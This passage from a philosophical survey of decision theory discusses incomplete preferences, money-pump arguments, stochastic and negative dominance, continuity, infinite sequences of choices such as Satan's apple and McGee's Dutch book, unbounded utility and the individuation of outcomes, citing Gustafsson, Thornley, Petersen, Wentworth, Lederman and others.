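Precaution doesn't help in a related case that Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, credits to Hedden. You can't compare a safari with a scuba diving holiday, and adding $50 to either one wouldn't make you prefer it. On Monday you must put $50 in one of two boxes, one holding safari tickets and the other scuba tickets. On Tuesday you choose a box. If you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the scuba tickets, you get a scuba holiday when you could have had the same holiday and $50. You can make the same kind of mistake on Tuesday whichever box you put the money in.

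Bradley identifies three claims that can't all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- You may choose any option to which you prefer no other available option.
- You may not take the box without the money on Tuesday.

Elga and Martin Peterson reject the first claim. Bradley rejects the second, and Thornley and Petersen in effect do too, since their rules forbid some options even though the agent prefers no other option still available. Hedden seems to reject the third, which fits his view that rationality concerns only single moments.

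Gustafsson discusses a case with the same structure, which he traces to Hammond, but he doesn't think it works as an exploitation scheme, because the exploiter might only end up exchanging one of the incomparable goods for the other. He also doesn't think every missed benefit is irrational, because in some infinite series of offers even agents with impeccable preferences must miss a benefit.

Many people will still think it irrational to waste the $50. If it is, Gustafsson's principles imply that you had no rational choice on Monday. By separability, Tuesday's choice was rational, so the mistake must have been Monday's. A choice can't become irrational because of what happens later, so putting the money in that box was irrational whatever you did next. The same reasoning applies to the other box. The puzzle doesn't settle whether the problem comes from the gap or from separability, but a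 rule that takes Monday's choice into account lets you have the gap without wasting the $50.

A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspects that such a rule only hides the problem, because once an agent has picked a plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete.

### Which other axioms depend on completeness?

If the argument for completeness fails, several of Gustafsson's other arguments fail with it.

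| Requirement | Does the argument assume completeness? |
|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | No |
| No cycles of weak preference that include a strict one | No |
| Transitivity of strict preference | Yes |
| Full transitivity | Yes |
| Weak independence | No |
| Strong independence, as the representation theorem needs it | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes |

As with transitivity, someone can violate independence by having no preference where the axiom requires one, which may leave nothing to exploit. The traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok might have a preferential gap between a coin toss for Cardiff or Amsterdam and a coin toss for Bangkok or Amsterdam. Weak independence rules out preferring the second toss, but only strong independence requires preferring the first.

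Coherence arguments still rule out many preferences when completeness is dropped. Gustafsson's argument against Allais's preferences doesn't assume completeness, since those preferences include two strict preferences that an exploiter can use. Petersen's results require Suzumura consistency, which forbids cycles of weak preference that include a strict one. Walter Bossert and Suzumura showed that preferences meet this condition if and only if some complete and transitive ranking extends them, keeping every preference and indifference the agent already has and adding the missing ones. Usually many rankings would do this, and the condition doesn't require the agent to adopt any of them.

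## Choosing with incomplete preferences over many trades and under uncertainty

The money pumps aimed at preferential gaps consist of a few offers that the agent knows about in advance. An agent that expects many trades, without knowing which ones, has to choose between gambles over things it can't compare. It needs a theory of choice under uncertainty for incomplete preferences, like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides for complete preferences.

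### Several utility functions instead of one

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that completeness was open to doubt. They thought a theory without it was possible, with utility as a vector instead of a single number, but never worked it out. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, looked for a single utility function that respects every preference and indifference the agent has. Such a function also ranks options that the agent can't compare, so we can't recover the agent's preferences from it. Aumann (1964) found that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated and gave stronger assumptions under which it holds.

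Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, solve this problem with a set of utility functions, U. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when

EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every utility function u in U.

If the functions disagree, the agent has a preferential gap. With finitely many outcomes, and in many infinite cases, a transitive agent's preferences can be represented this way if and only if they satisfy independence and a form of continuity.

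An example from Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, shows how this works. David and John have to choose a pizza together, and their utilities are as follows:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If we treat the pair as one agent with two utility functions, that agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't compare anchovy with either. It can still compare some gambles involving anchovy. For example, a coin toss between anchovy and pepperoni has an expected utility of 2.5 for David and 2 for John, so the agent prefers it to mushroom.

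The set of functions is not unique. Adding the sum of the two functions as a third would leave the represented preferences unchanged, because the sum can't fall when neither function does. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences only if they generate the same larger set through rescaling, adding constants, summing and taking limits. The sum is also a utility function of Aumann's kind. It gives pepperoni 5, anchovy 4 and mushroom 3, so it ranks all three, although the agent has a preference only between pepperoni and mushroom.

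Beliefs can be incomplete too. Someone with imprecise credences may have one utility function and many probability functions. More generally, an agent might have a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function, and prefer X to Y only if the pairs agree. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms guarantees only that at least one member of the set is such a pair. Other members may value the same outcome differently in different states. Nau needs a stronger axiom to represent the preferences by pairs alone.

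### A committee whose members each hold a veto

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) interprets an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. If there are finitely many options and no uncertainty, any preferences without cycles match those of some such committee. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension of the preferences.

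Wentworth had financial markets in mind. Each trader refuses any deal that makes them worse off, so nobody can money-pump the market as a whole. But no single utility function describes the market, because the deals it accepts depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders.

An agent with a gap between two options may in principle choose either, but the committee interpretation adds the assumption that it keeps the one it already has, even when this means missing a gain. Wentworth at first saw nothing wrong with such preferences but later concluded that they lead to dominated results.

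### Completing preferences by contract

David and John would both rather have pepperoni than mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the two sign a contract before any offers arrive, in which John agrees not to veto the first trade and David agrees not to veto the second. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

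The contract may need some randomness to be fair. Suppose John and David will get a mushroom pizza with probability 1/3 or an anchovy pizza with probability 2/3, and then have one chance to swap it for a topping drawn at random from the five. John's concession replaces mushroom with anchovy with probability 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. David's concession replaces anchovy with pepperoni with probability 2/3 × 1/5 = 2/15. David would gain 2 points with probability 1/15 and lose 1 point with probability 2/15, so his expected gain would be zero and he would have no reason to sign.

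They can fix this by tossing a coin to decide whether David has to give up his veto. Anchovy then appears as often as it would without a contract, and the only overall change is a 1/15 shift in probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Each gains 1/15 of a point in expectation.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar contract is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't compare C with either. If there is no such trio, we can treat the remaining gaps as ties, and a single utility function fits the preferences. They conclude that agents with gaps have a reason to commit themselves until they maximise a single utility function.

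They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. The committee members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They also have to agree on how likely each offer is. If one of the offers is certain never to come, they gain nothing from the contract.

### Thornley's reply

Thornley objects that the argument assumes the veto rule. Under his Caprice Rule, an agent that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni won't stay with mushroom, so it doesn't need a contract. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The argument therefore applies only when a designer with foresight shapes an agent that doesn't look ahead.

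Even such a designer may gain nothing. Suppose the agent has to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. In one scenario, taking the album leads to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, so taking the egg is a mistake. In the other, taking the egg leads to an offer of the album plus a dollar, so taking the album is a mistake. If the scenarios are equally likely and the agent takes the egg with probability p, its chance of a dominated result is

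0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

A commitment changes only p, so it makes no difference here. But if the scenarios instead have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the designer can lower the chance of a dominated result to 0.4 by committing the agent to the album. To lower it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, which would let it use the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth answers that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley extends the rule to cover this case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will offer the egg plus a dollar for the album, and the agent would accept with probability p. Taking the album is then a gamble that gives the egg plus a dollar with probability p/2 and the album otherwise. The agent can compare this gamble with the plain egg, and if it prefers neither, it may choose either.

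Wentworth also points out that the agent in Thornley's examples never prefers to keep its gaps and is at most indifferent to losing them. Thornley accepts that this is a problem for anyone who wants the gaps to last. Timothy Luke Williamson argues that agents will often want to keep their gaps, because filling one can lead to choices elsewhere that look bad by the agent's current preferences.

The geometry behind Wald's theorem shows that if David and John can randomise between plans that cover every possible offer, then any plan that is Pareto efficient for the two of them maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. For example, the contract with the coin toss maximises a sum in which David's utility has twice the weight of John's. With these weights, anchovy and pepperoni each score 7 points and mushroom scores 4, so a coin can decide between anchovy and pepperoni.

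Wentworth and Lorell are right that, in a given problem, avoiding dominated plans makes the pair act like an expected utility maximiser. But different undominated plans can correspond to different weights, and the pair may have no preference between those plans.

### Do repeated choices fill the gaps?

A policy that protects an agent from losses may also gradually remove the gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent turns down the egg plus a dollar in favour of the album. If it must never choose anything worse than an option it has turned down, it can't later swap the album for the egg alone, so it now acts as though it preferred the album to the egg. After enough choices of this kind, it might act as though its preferences were complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this the trammelling concern.

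Petersen's answer depends on what the agent could foresee. If the agent knew every choice it might face, it chose between whole plans at the start, and following one plan doesn't make the others unacceptable in retrospect. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer the hay to the water.

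Petersen proves limits on how far an agent will fill the gaps in its preferences when it faces choices it had never considered and chance plays no part. If these choices involve only the original options, the agent fills no gaps. If new options appear, it may fill some gaps, but the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many it fills. For some sets of options, the agent will never complete its preferences, however many choices it faces.

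Wentworth objects that this moves the whole process to the start, when the agent picks a plan, and that from then on the agent acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replies that an agent that picks the album over the egg plus a dollar might pick differently if it faced the same choice again, which an agent with a strict preference for the album would not do.

They partly answer different questions. Petersen shows that an agent can still have preference gaps when it judges plans. But someone who watches the agent carry out a single plan may see no sign of them. That matters if one wants the gaps to influence later behaviour, as in Thornley's proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down.

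### Two boxes and a dollar

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle that arises even in a single choice. A coin toss has decided which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, but you don't know how the coin landed. Someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Egg | Album |
| Right box | Album + $1 | Egg + $1 |

The right box seems better because it gives you the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar. Every utility function in your set gives it a higher expected utility, provided that each assigns positive value to the extra dollar. But you would not prefer the right box if you knew how the coin had landed, because an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. You know this in advance, which seems to be a reason not to prefer the right box now.

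The contract between David and John has the same structure. In some cases it gives them anchovy instead of mushroom, and in others pepperoni instead of anchovy. It improves their overall chances but never gives them a pizza they both prefer to the one they would otherwise have had. So someone who thinks it reasonable to take the left box can also think it reasonable not to sign.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend taking the right box by appealing to stochastic dominance, which requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives you the same chances of outcomes you prefer. Under the opposing principle, statewise maximality, you need not prefer one gamble to another if you wouldn't prefer its outcome in any state.

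One argument for statewise maximality is that you may defer to what you would think if you knew all the facts. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference fails for other attitudes, such as indifference. Suppose one gamble pays an extra dollar if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays it if the coin lands tails. You should be indifferent between them now, even though you would prefer one of them if you knew how the coin had landed.

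Another argument is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to. Francis and Gustafsson agree, but think we should look at the particular ways in which one outcome is better than another. Suppose the boxes contain careers as a lawyer and a poet. The lawyer earns more and the poet has more fulfilling work. Each box gives you the same chance of fulfilling work, but the right box gives you a higher expected income, so the two things you care about together favour the right box.

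Their main argument concerns whether you care which side of a coin brings which prize. If one prize is better than the other in every respect, such as an egg and a dose of poison, you presumably don't. They show that the same must then be true of the egg and the album. Consider four gambles with three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Egg | Album | Poison |
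| Gamble 2 | Poison | Album | Egg |
| Gamble 3 | Album | Poison | Egg |
| Gamble 4 | Album | Egg | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the next only by a swap of poison with the egg or the album, so you should be indifferent between them. By transitivity, you are also indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These have the same outcome in state 3, so you can ignore that state. In the other two states, they differ only by a swap of the egg and the album, so you should be indifferent between the left box and a box with the same contents reversed. The right box is better than the reversed box by a dollar in both states, so you should prefer it to the left box.

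The argument uses the sure-thing principle, Savage's version of independence, under which we compare two gambles by ignoring any state in which they have the same outcome. A critic could also object that the premise about poison is too close to the conclusion. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the premise covers only prizes that are easy to compare, and that rejecting it would require giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities alone.

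### Marbles and matchsticks

Accepting stochastic dominance doesn't settle every case. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who collects both. She values each additional marble or matchstick equally and doesn't mind risk, but she can't compare some trades between the two. In particular, she has no preference between her present collection and either of these changes:

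- 4 more matchsticks and 2 fewer marbles;
- 2 fewer matchsticks and 4 more marbles.

Lederman then offers her the Hard Game, in which a coin toss decides between these two changes. On average she would gain one matchstick and one marble, which she would like, but she doesn't prefer either possible result to what she has. Under a principle Lederman calls negative dominance, you may prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. This rules out preferring the game to what she has. It allows you to prefer the right box in Hare's case, because you prefer the egg plus a dollar in the right box to the plain egg in the left one.

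Lederman proves that independence requires Mira to prefer the game. The pair (4, −2) stands for a gain of 4 matchsticks and a loss of 2 marbles.

1. Mira is indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0), because she values matchsticks equally and doesn't mind risk. The same goes for an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By independence, she is indifferent between keeping what she has and a roll of a four-sided die that gives each of these four results an equal chance.
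3. Now improve two of the results, changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). She must prefer the improved roll to what she has.
4. The improved roll has two halves. One gives (−4, 4) or (0, 4), which is worth the same to her as (−2, 4). The other gives (4, 0) or (4, −4), which is worth the same as (4, −2).
5. By independence again, the improved roll is worth the same to her as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

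The conflict doesn't depend on Mira's unusual tastes. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) derives similar results for agents who value each extra item less than the last, and for many ways of trading one good against another.

We can think of Mira as a committee with one member who wants marbles and another who wants matchsticks. Each expects to gain an item from the Hard Game, so both vote for it, even though one of them will object to the result whichever way the coin lands.

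Francis and Gustafsson think we should give up negative dominance. They imagine a choice between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both linearly would presumably prefer the first offer, but they might not prefer it to either package in the toss.

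Lederman is less sure. Mira would have no preference among her collection and the two changes. It would be strange if she then had to prefer a coin toss between two of them to the third, since she doesn't care about coin tosses for their own sake. Lederman shows that one can give up independence and keep both negative dominance and stochastic dominance. In the resulting theory, Mira values a gamble at its average whenever she can compare all its prizes with one another, which she can't do in the Hard Game.

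Defenders of this theory can't simply rely on the usual case for violating independence. Allais's preferences come from caution, and most people who defend them think that caution is permissible but not required. Mira isn't cautious, but the theory still requires her to violate independence.

### A reason for completeness?

Agents with complete preferences avoid these conflicts because they can satisfy independence, stochastic dominance and negative dominance together. This is some evidence that rational preferences are complete, but Lederman thinks it is weak because gambles may be a poor guide to the value of outcomes. For example, the difficulty of saying which of two casino gambles is worth more gives us no reason to doubt our easy ranking of two bundles of dollar bills. It is also unclear what reason Mira could have to form a preference between two collections if she knows that neither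 is better for her.

The puzzles also don't show that gaps in preferences force a dominated result. If Mira turns down the Hard Game, she keeps her current collection, and she doesn't prefer either prize to it. But she can end up with a dominated result if she considers related gambles one at a time. Suppose Lederman offers her a second game that depends on the same coin toss, with the prizes reversed. The two games together give her 2 more matchsticks and 2 more marbles however the coin lands, so refusing both is dominated across states. Elga's pair of bets poses the same problem for imprecise credences.

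Even if Mira accepts negative dominance, she can avoid the mistake by planning for both games at once, because she prefers the combined result to what she has. If she instead follows independence, she accepts each game on its own and needs no such plan. This is a practical reason to keep independence and give up negative dominance, and it doesn't require her to form any new preference between marbles and matchsticks. She then has to accept that she can prefer a gamble because it gives her a better overall chance of the things she wants, even if she doesn't prefer any of its prizes.

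## Continuity, infinite sequences of trades and unbounded utility

Continuity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend by showing that people who violate it can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death to get the second bar. Continuity requires them to accept a small enough risk, but no finite series of offers can force a sure loss on them if they refuse.

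The candy lover compares prospects by the chance of survival and, only when that is tied, by the expected number of candy bars. Both are averages weighted by probability, so the candy lover's later preferences, like those of an expected utility maximiser, never conflict with their earlier ones, and they can work backwards to a plan that no other plan dominates.

Gustafsson mentions a more general rule of this kind, which compares the chances of the worst outcome first, then those of the next worst, and so on. It satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and no money pump leads to a sure loss for someone who follows it.

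### A fixed price for a tiny change

Gustafsson's argument for continuity therefore relies on something close to exploitation. Suppose the candy lover holds a gamble that gives them two bars but carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. An exploiter offers to remove the risk for ten cents. If two bars minus ten cents are still better than one bar, the candy lover accepts, because they prefer one bar to the gamble. They would pay the same ten cents however small the risk, so the exploiter collects a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the prospect. Someone with the opposite attitude, who prefers any chance of paradise to a good meal, would likewise pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of paradise.

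Gustafsson grants that a ban on such payments may be less plausible than a ban on sure losses. Mr. S. paid $25 for a job he could have kept for free, but the candy lover gets a lower risk of death for ten cents. The price is excessive only if death is finitely worse than missing a candy bar. If death is infinitely worse, the candy lover should be willing to pay any finite sum for the slightest reduction in risk. Gustafsson finds this fanatical but concedes that an infinite difference might justify it. He concludes that his argument is compelling for agents who have no rationally permitted infinite differences in their preferences.

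This concession undermines most of the argument. Given the other three axioms, an agent that violates continuity treats one difference as infinitely larger than another. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that treating differences as infinite is irrational, and the ten-cent payment doesn't provide one.

Few people put survival before everything else, as the example of crossing a street to pick up ten dollars suggests, but that doesn't make such a preference incoherent.

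### An endless series of raises

Expected utility maximisers may also end up making dominated choices. The argument that they avoid them works backwards from the last choice, and Gustafsson considers a series that has no last choice. Someone offers you a dollar, then another, and so on forever. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must return all the money and pay a dollar more. Each offer seems worth accepting, yet accepting all of them leaves you worse off than refusing the first. If a preference for more money required you to accept them all, money-pump arguments would prove too much, because they would imply that a preference with nothing wrong with it is irrational.

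Gustafsson replies with a proof by contradiction. If rationality required you to accept every offer, you would foresee at the first offer that accepting it leads to losing a dollar, so you would refuse. Rationality therefore can't require you to accept every offer. He also argues that rationality doesn't permit you to accept them all, using a form of backward induction that rules out an option if it could rationally lead to something worse than every rational result of the alternative.

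This doesn't tell you when to stop. If you ended every such series at the first opportunity, the exploiter could open by offering to go away for fifty cents. If you planned to stop at some enormous sum, you would want to continue once you had it. If you used a random draw with a small fixed probability of stopping at each offer, you might be tempted to draw again when the result was to stop. Gustafsson tentatively suggests walking away with what you had at the start.

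Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, not passing up a sure gain.

### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes a harder case. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1, whatever she does about the other pieces. If she takes finitely many others, she can add piece 1 and still stay, and if she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled with or without it. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

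Satan's argument fails if Eve decides about all the pieces at once. If there were finitely many pieces, some combination would be best, and it would have to include every piece that improves whatever combination it is added to. But there are infinitely many pieces, and no combination is best. Eve should take some large finite number, although she could always have taken one more.

If she decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on how her choices affect one another. She does well if she can irrevocably bind herself to take a million pieces and no more. She can also refuse a piece if she believes that taking it would break her resolve and lead her to take all the rest. But the influence of one choice on later ones must be extremely reliable. If she still had a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many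 with probability 1.

Suppose instead that Eve can't bind herself and believes that her present choice has no effect on later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality then requires her to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite group of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and concerned only with Eve's interests. Every adviser should recommend taking their piece, because advising against it would not change what the others recommend. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational.

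Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. The defence would also be a problem for money-pump arguments, since Mr. S. too could have kept his $25 if he had been able to bind himself to refuse every offer.

Gustafsson's proof doesn't help Eve. In his series, refusing an offer ends the offers, whereas Satan offers Eve every piece regardless of what she did before. If she expects to take all the later pieces anyway, refusing the first only leaves her with less apple. We can therefore suppose, without contradiction, that rationality requires her to take every piece.

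Distinguishing exploitation from a missed gain doesn't help either. Suppose Satan offers Eve money instead of apple, in amounts of 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, and fines her two dollars if she accepts infinitely many offers. If she accepts them all, she gains one dollar and loses two, which leaves her a dollar poorer than if she had refused them all. This is exploitation in Gustafsson's sense, and it requires only that she prefer more money to less. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* argues similarly from the original puzzle that money pumps can exploit agents whose preferences have no obvious defect. It concludes that money-pump arguments are invalid unless binding, or some account of how agents deliberate, can solve such puzzles.

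A defender of money pumps could deny that anyone could make infinitely many choices, or that Eve should treat her later choices as fixed. It seems more reasonable to apply the arguments only to finite series of choices. Expected utility maximisers can always avoid a dominated plan in a finite series, and Mr. S. can't, so his loss is still evidence about his preferences. But this restriction weakens preferential invulnerability, which was supposed to cover every possible situation.

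### McGee's infinite Dutch book

In 1999 Vann McGee published a Dutch book against people whose credences obey all the laws of probability. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and you can accept any of an infinite list of bets. The first four pay as follows, in pounds, depending on when the first tails comes up:

| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
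| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 |

Each bet has an expected value of £1. Bet 2, for instance, has a 1/2 chance of losing £4 and a 1/4 chance of winning £12. But a loss on the next bet cancels each large win. If the first tails comes on toss 4, for example, bet 4 wins £80 and bet 5 loses £80. If you accept all the bets, you lose £1 whatever happens.

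If you accept only the first ten bets, you have a 1/1,024 chance of winning £11,263 and otherwise lose £1, so the expected value is £10. Each further bet makes the possible win larger and less likely, and after infinitely many bets no possible win remains.

The book works only if utility is unbounded, an observation that a reader's comment on the online essay *Trust in Bayes* credits to McGee. If your utility is bounded above and below, the expected utility of the first n bets approaches that of the whole set as n increases. If every new bet raised your expected utility, the whole set would then be better than no bets. Bounded utility doesn't protect Eve from Satan's fine, though, because the fine applies only to infinite sets of offers and so doesn't affect the value of any finite set.

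Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases. This matters for countable additivity, a proposed law of probability that requires your credence that some claim on an infinite list of incompatible claims is true to equal the sum of your credences in each of them. In their example, the angel Gabriel thinks God is equally likely to choose any of infinitely many planets, so his credence in each is infinitesimal. For each planet n, he accepts a bet that costs him $2 if God chooses that planet and pays him $1/2ⁿ otherwise. Whichever planet God chooses, Gabriel loses $2 on one bet and wins less than $1 in total on the others. But if faultless credences can also lead to a sure loss, as McGee's bets seem to show, Gabriel's loss doesn't prove that he is irrational.

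Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, thinks this dismisses the argument too quickly. McGee's book requires stakes of unlimited size, which no real bookmaker could cover. Lopez-Wild cites a theorem by the statistician David Freedman about infinite sets of bets whose running total never passes a fixed limit. Such books can exploit people who violate countable additivity but not people who satisfy it, so Lopez-Wild takes the losses to be avoidable and therefore a sign of irrationality.

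### A ticket worth more than any prize

Unbounded utility also causes trouble when there are only a couple of choices. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

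½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. A ticket for the game is therefore worth more than any finite sum to someone who values every dollar equally. But the prize is always finite. Whatever such a person has won, they would rather have a ticket for a new game, and would pay to swap.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, turn this into a money pump against Lin. She holds ticket A and doesn't know what it has won. A stranger holds ticket B, for a separate game with the same chances. The stranger will visit Lin, tell her what A has won, then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She can prevent the visit by paying $50.

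Lin knows that she would accept the swap whatever A has won, so the visit would leave her with ticket B and $100 less. She now thinks the two tickets are equally good, so she would rather keep A and lose only $50. She pays the $50, although she could have kept A for free by letting the stranger come and declining the swap.

Russell and Isaacs point out that Lin's case differs from Eve's and from McGee's. In those cases, every plan is worse than some other plan, so it's hard to blame someone just for following an inferior one. But Lin could have followed a plan that no other plan dominates. Hedden's view that rationality concerns only single moments would excuse her, but it would also excuse Mr. S.

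Gustafsson defends expected utility theory only for prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, so Lin is not a counterexample to his conclusion. But his reasoning against Mr. S. also applies to her. Like him, she looks ahead, ignores options she has lost, and pays for something she could have kept for free. If this shows that cyclic preferences are irrational, it seems to show that her preferences are irrational too.

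### Should utility have a limit?

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's trouble to the principle that you should prefer one option to another now if you would prefer it after learning the answer to some question, whatever that answer turned out to be. For questions with finitely many answers, this is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. They think the same arguments support it for questions with infinitely many answers. Lin can't satisfy this extended principle, because she would prefer B whatever she learned about A, and A whatever she learned about B.

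A limit on utility would solve the problem, but Russell and Isaacs show that a weaker condition is enough. The condition rules out any infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. A trip to the aquarium is at least twice as good as a trip to the park, relative to staying at home, if you like a 50% chance of going to the aquarium and a 50% chance of staying at home at least as much as going to the park for certain.

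This condition permits infinite differences in value. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who prefers any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. She violates continuity, yet she satisfies the extended principle and avoids Lin's losses. They think there is little reason to accept continuity except that it makes the mathematics easier.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead keeps unbounded utility and gives the St Petersburg gamble an infinite number as its expected value. A 50% chance of getting the gamble is then worth half as much. This theory also violates continuity. Russell and Isaacs object to all theories of this kind because an outcome worth exactly as much as the gamble would be better than every prize the gamble could pay, and so better than the gamble itself.

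The main objection to limiting utility is that it seems to require indifference to very large goods. McGee objects that, if utility has a limit, there is some future date such that you would give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs note that this assumes the bar adds the same utility however happy your future will be. Arntzenius and colleagues give an example that avoids this assumption. For any probability above zero, however small, there is some number of extra years such that Methuselah would give up a dollar for that chance of living them. These preferences seem reasonable, but no bounded utility function represents them.

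Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find serious problems both for theories that recommend pursuing tiny chances of enormous goods and for theories that don't. Theories that don't tend to require extreme risk aversion. They can also make a choice depend on what happened in remote parts of the universe that the agent can't affect. Theories that do recommend pursuing such chances run into problems like Lin's.

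*Decision theory unbound* (2024) nevertheless argues that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. The online essay *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* instead suggests that accepting unbounded utility probably means no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

Russell and Isaacs admit that they don't know what to make of cases like Methuselah's. But they are reluctant to dismiss Lin's losses as worth accepting for the sake of unbounded utility, because someone who violates independence could dismiss their own losses in the same way.

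## What counts as an outcome, and whether coherence rules anything out

Every money pump depends on treating certain outcomes as the same. Mr. S. pays $25 at the start of the upfront pump because he would rather be a full professor with $25 less than an associate professor. But suppose he would also rather be an associate professor than "a full professor who paid for what he could have kept". He then refuses the first offer, becomes an associate professor and pays nothing. He can claim that his preferences among the three jobs haven't changed, and that the pump failed because its description of one outcome was too coarse.

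Gustafsson points out that if agents may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any series of choices is compatible with the ban on cyclic preferences, because describing the outcomes in more detail removes every apparent violation.

### Home, Rome or the mountains

The philosopher John Broome's example of this problem is a traveller called Maurice. Given a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, but he chooses mountaineering over staying home. This looks like a cycle. Maurice explains that staying home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. As Mamou (2018) sets out the case in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Maurice is ranking four outcomes, from best to worst:

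1. home, when the alternative was Rome;
2. Rome;
3. mountaineering;
4. home, when the alternative was mountaineering.

This ranking has no cycle, and the explanation is sensible. But the same method can be used to justify any choices. Suppose we label every option with the menu it came from, so that each labelled option appears on only one menu. We can then give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picks from each menu and 0 to everything else on it. Every choice now maximises utility, even if the agent picked at random.

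Transitivity still applies to the labelled options, but it constrains only comparisons that nobody can act on. Maurice's ranking implies that he prefers "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. He can never choose between these two, because if he could go mountaineering, Rome would not be his only alternative to staying home. Gustafsson calls such preferences non-practical. A money pump can't exploit them, since it would have to offer an impossible choice.

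### When the menu matters

The economist Amartya Sen described several people whose ranking of two things reasonably depends on what else is available. In one case, a guest picks one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples, politely takes the small one. Another person always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a medium slice and a small one, they take the small one. If the host adds a large slice, they take the medium one, so adding an option they don't take reverses their choice between the other two.

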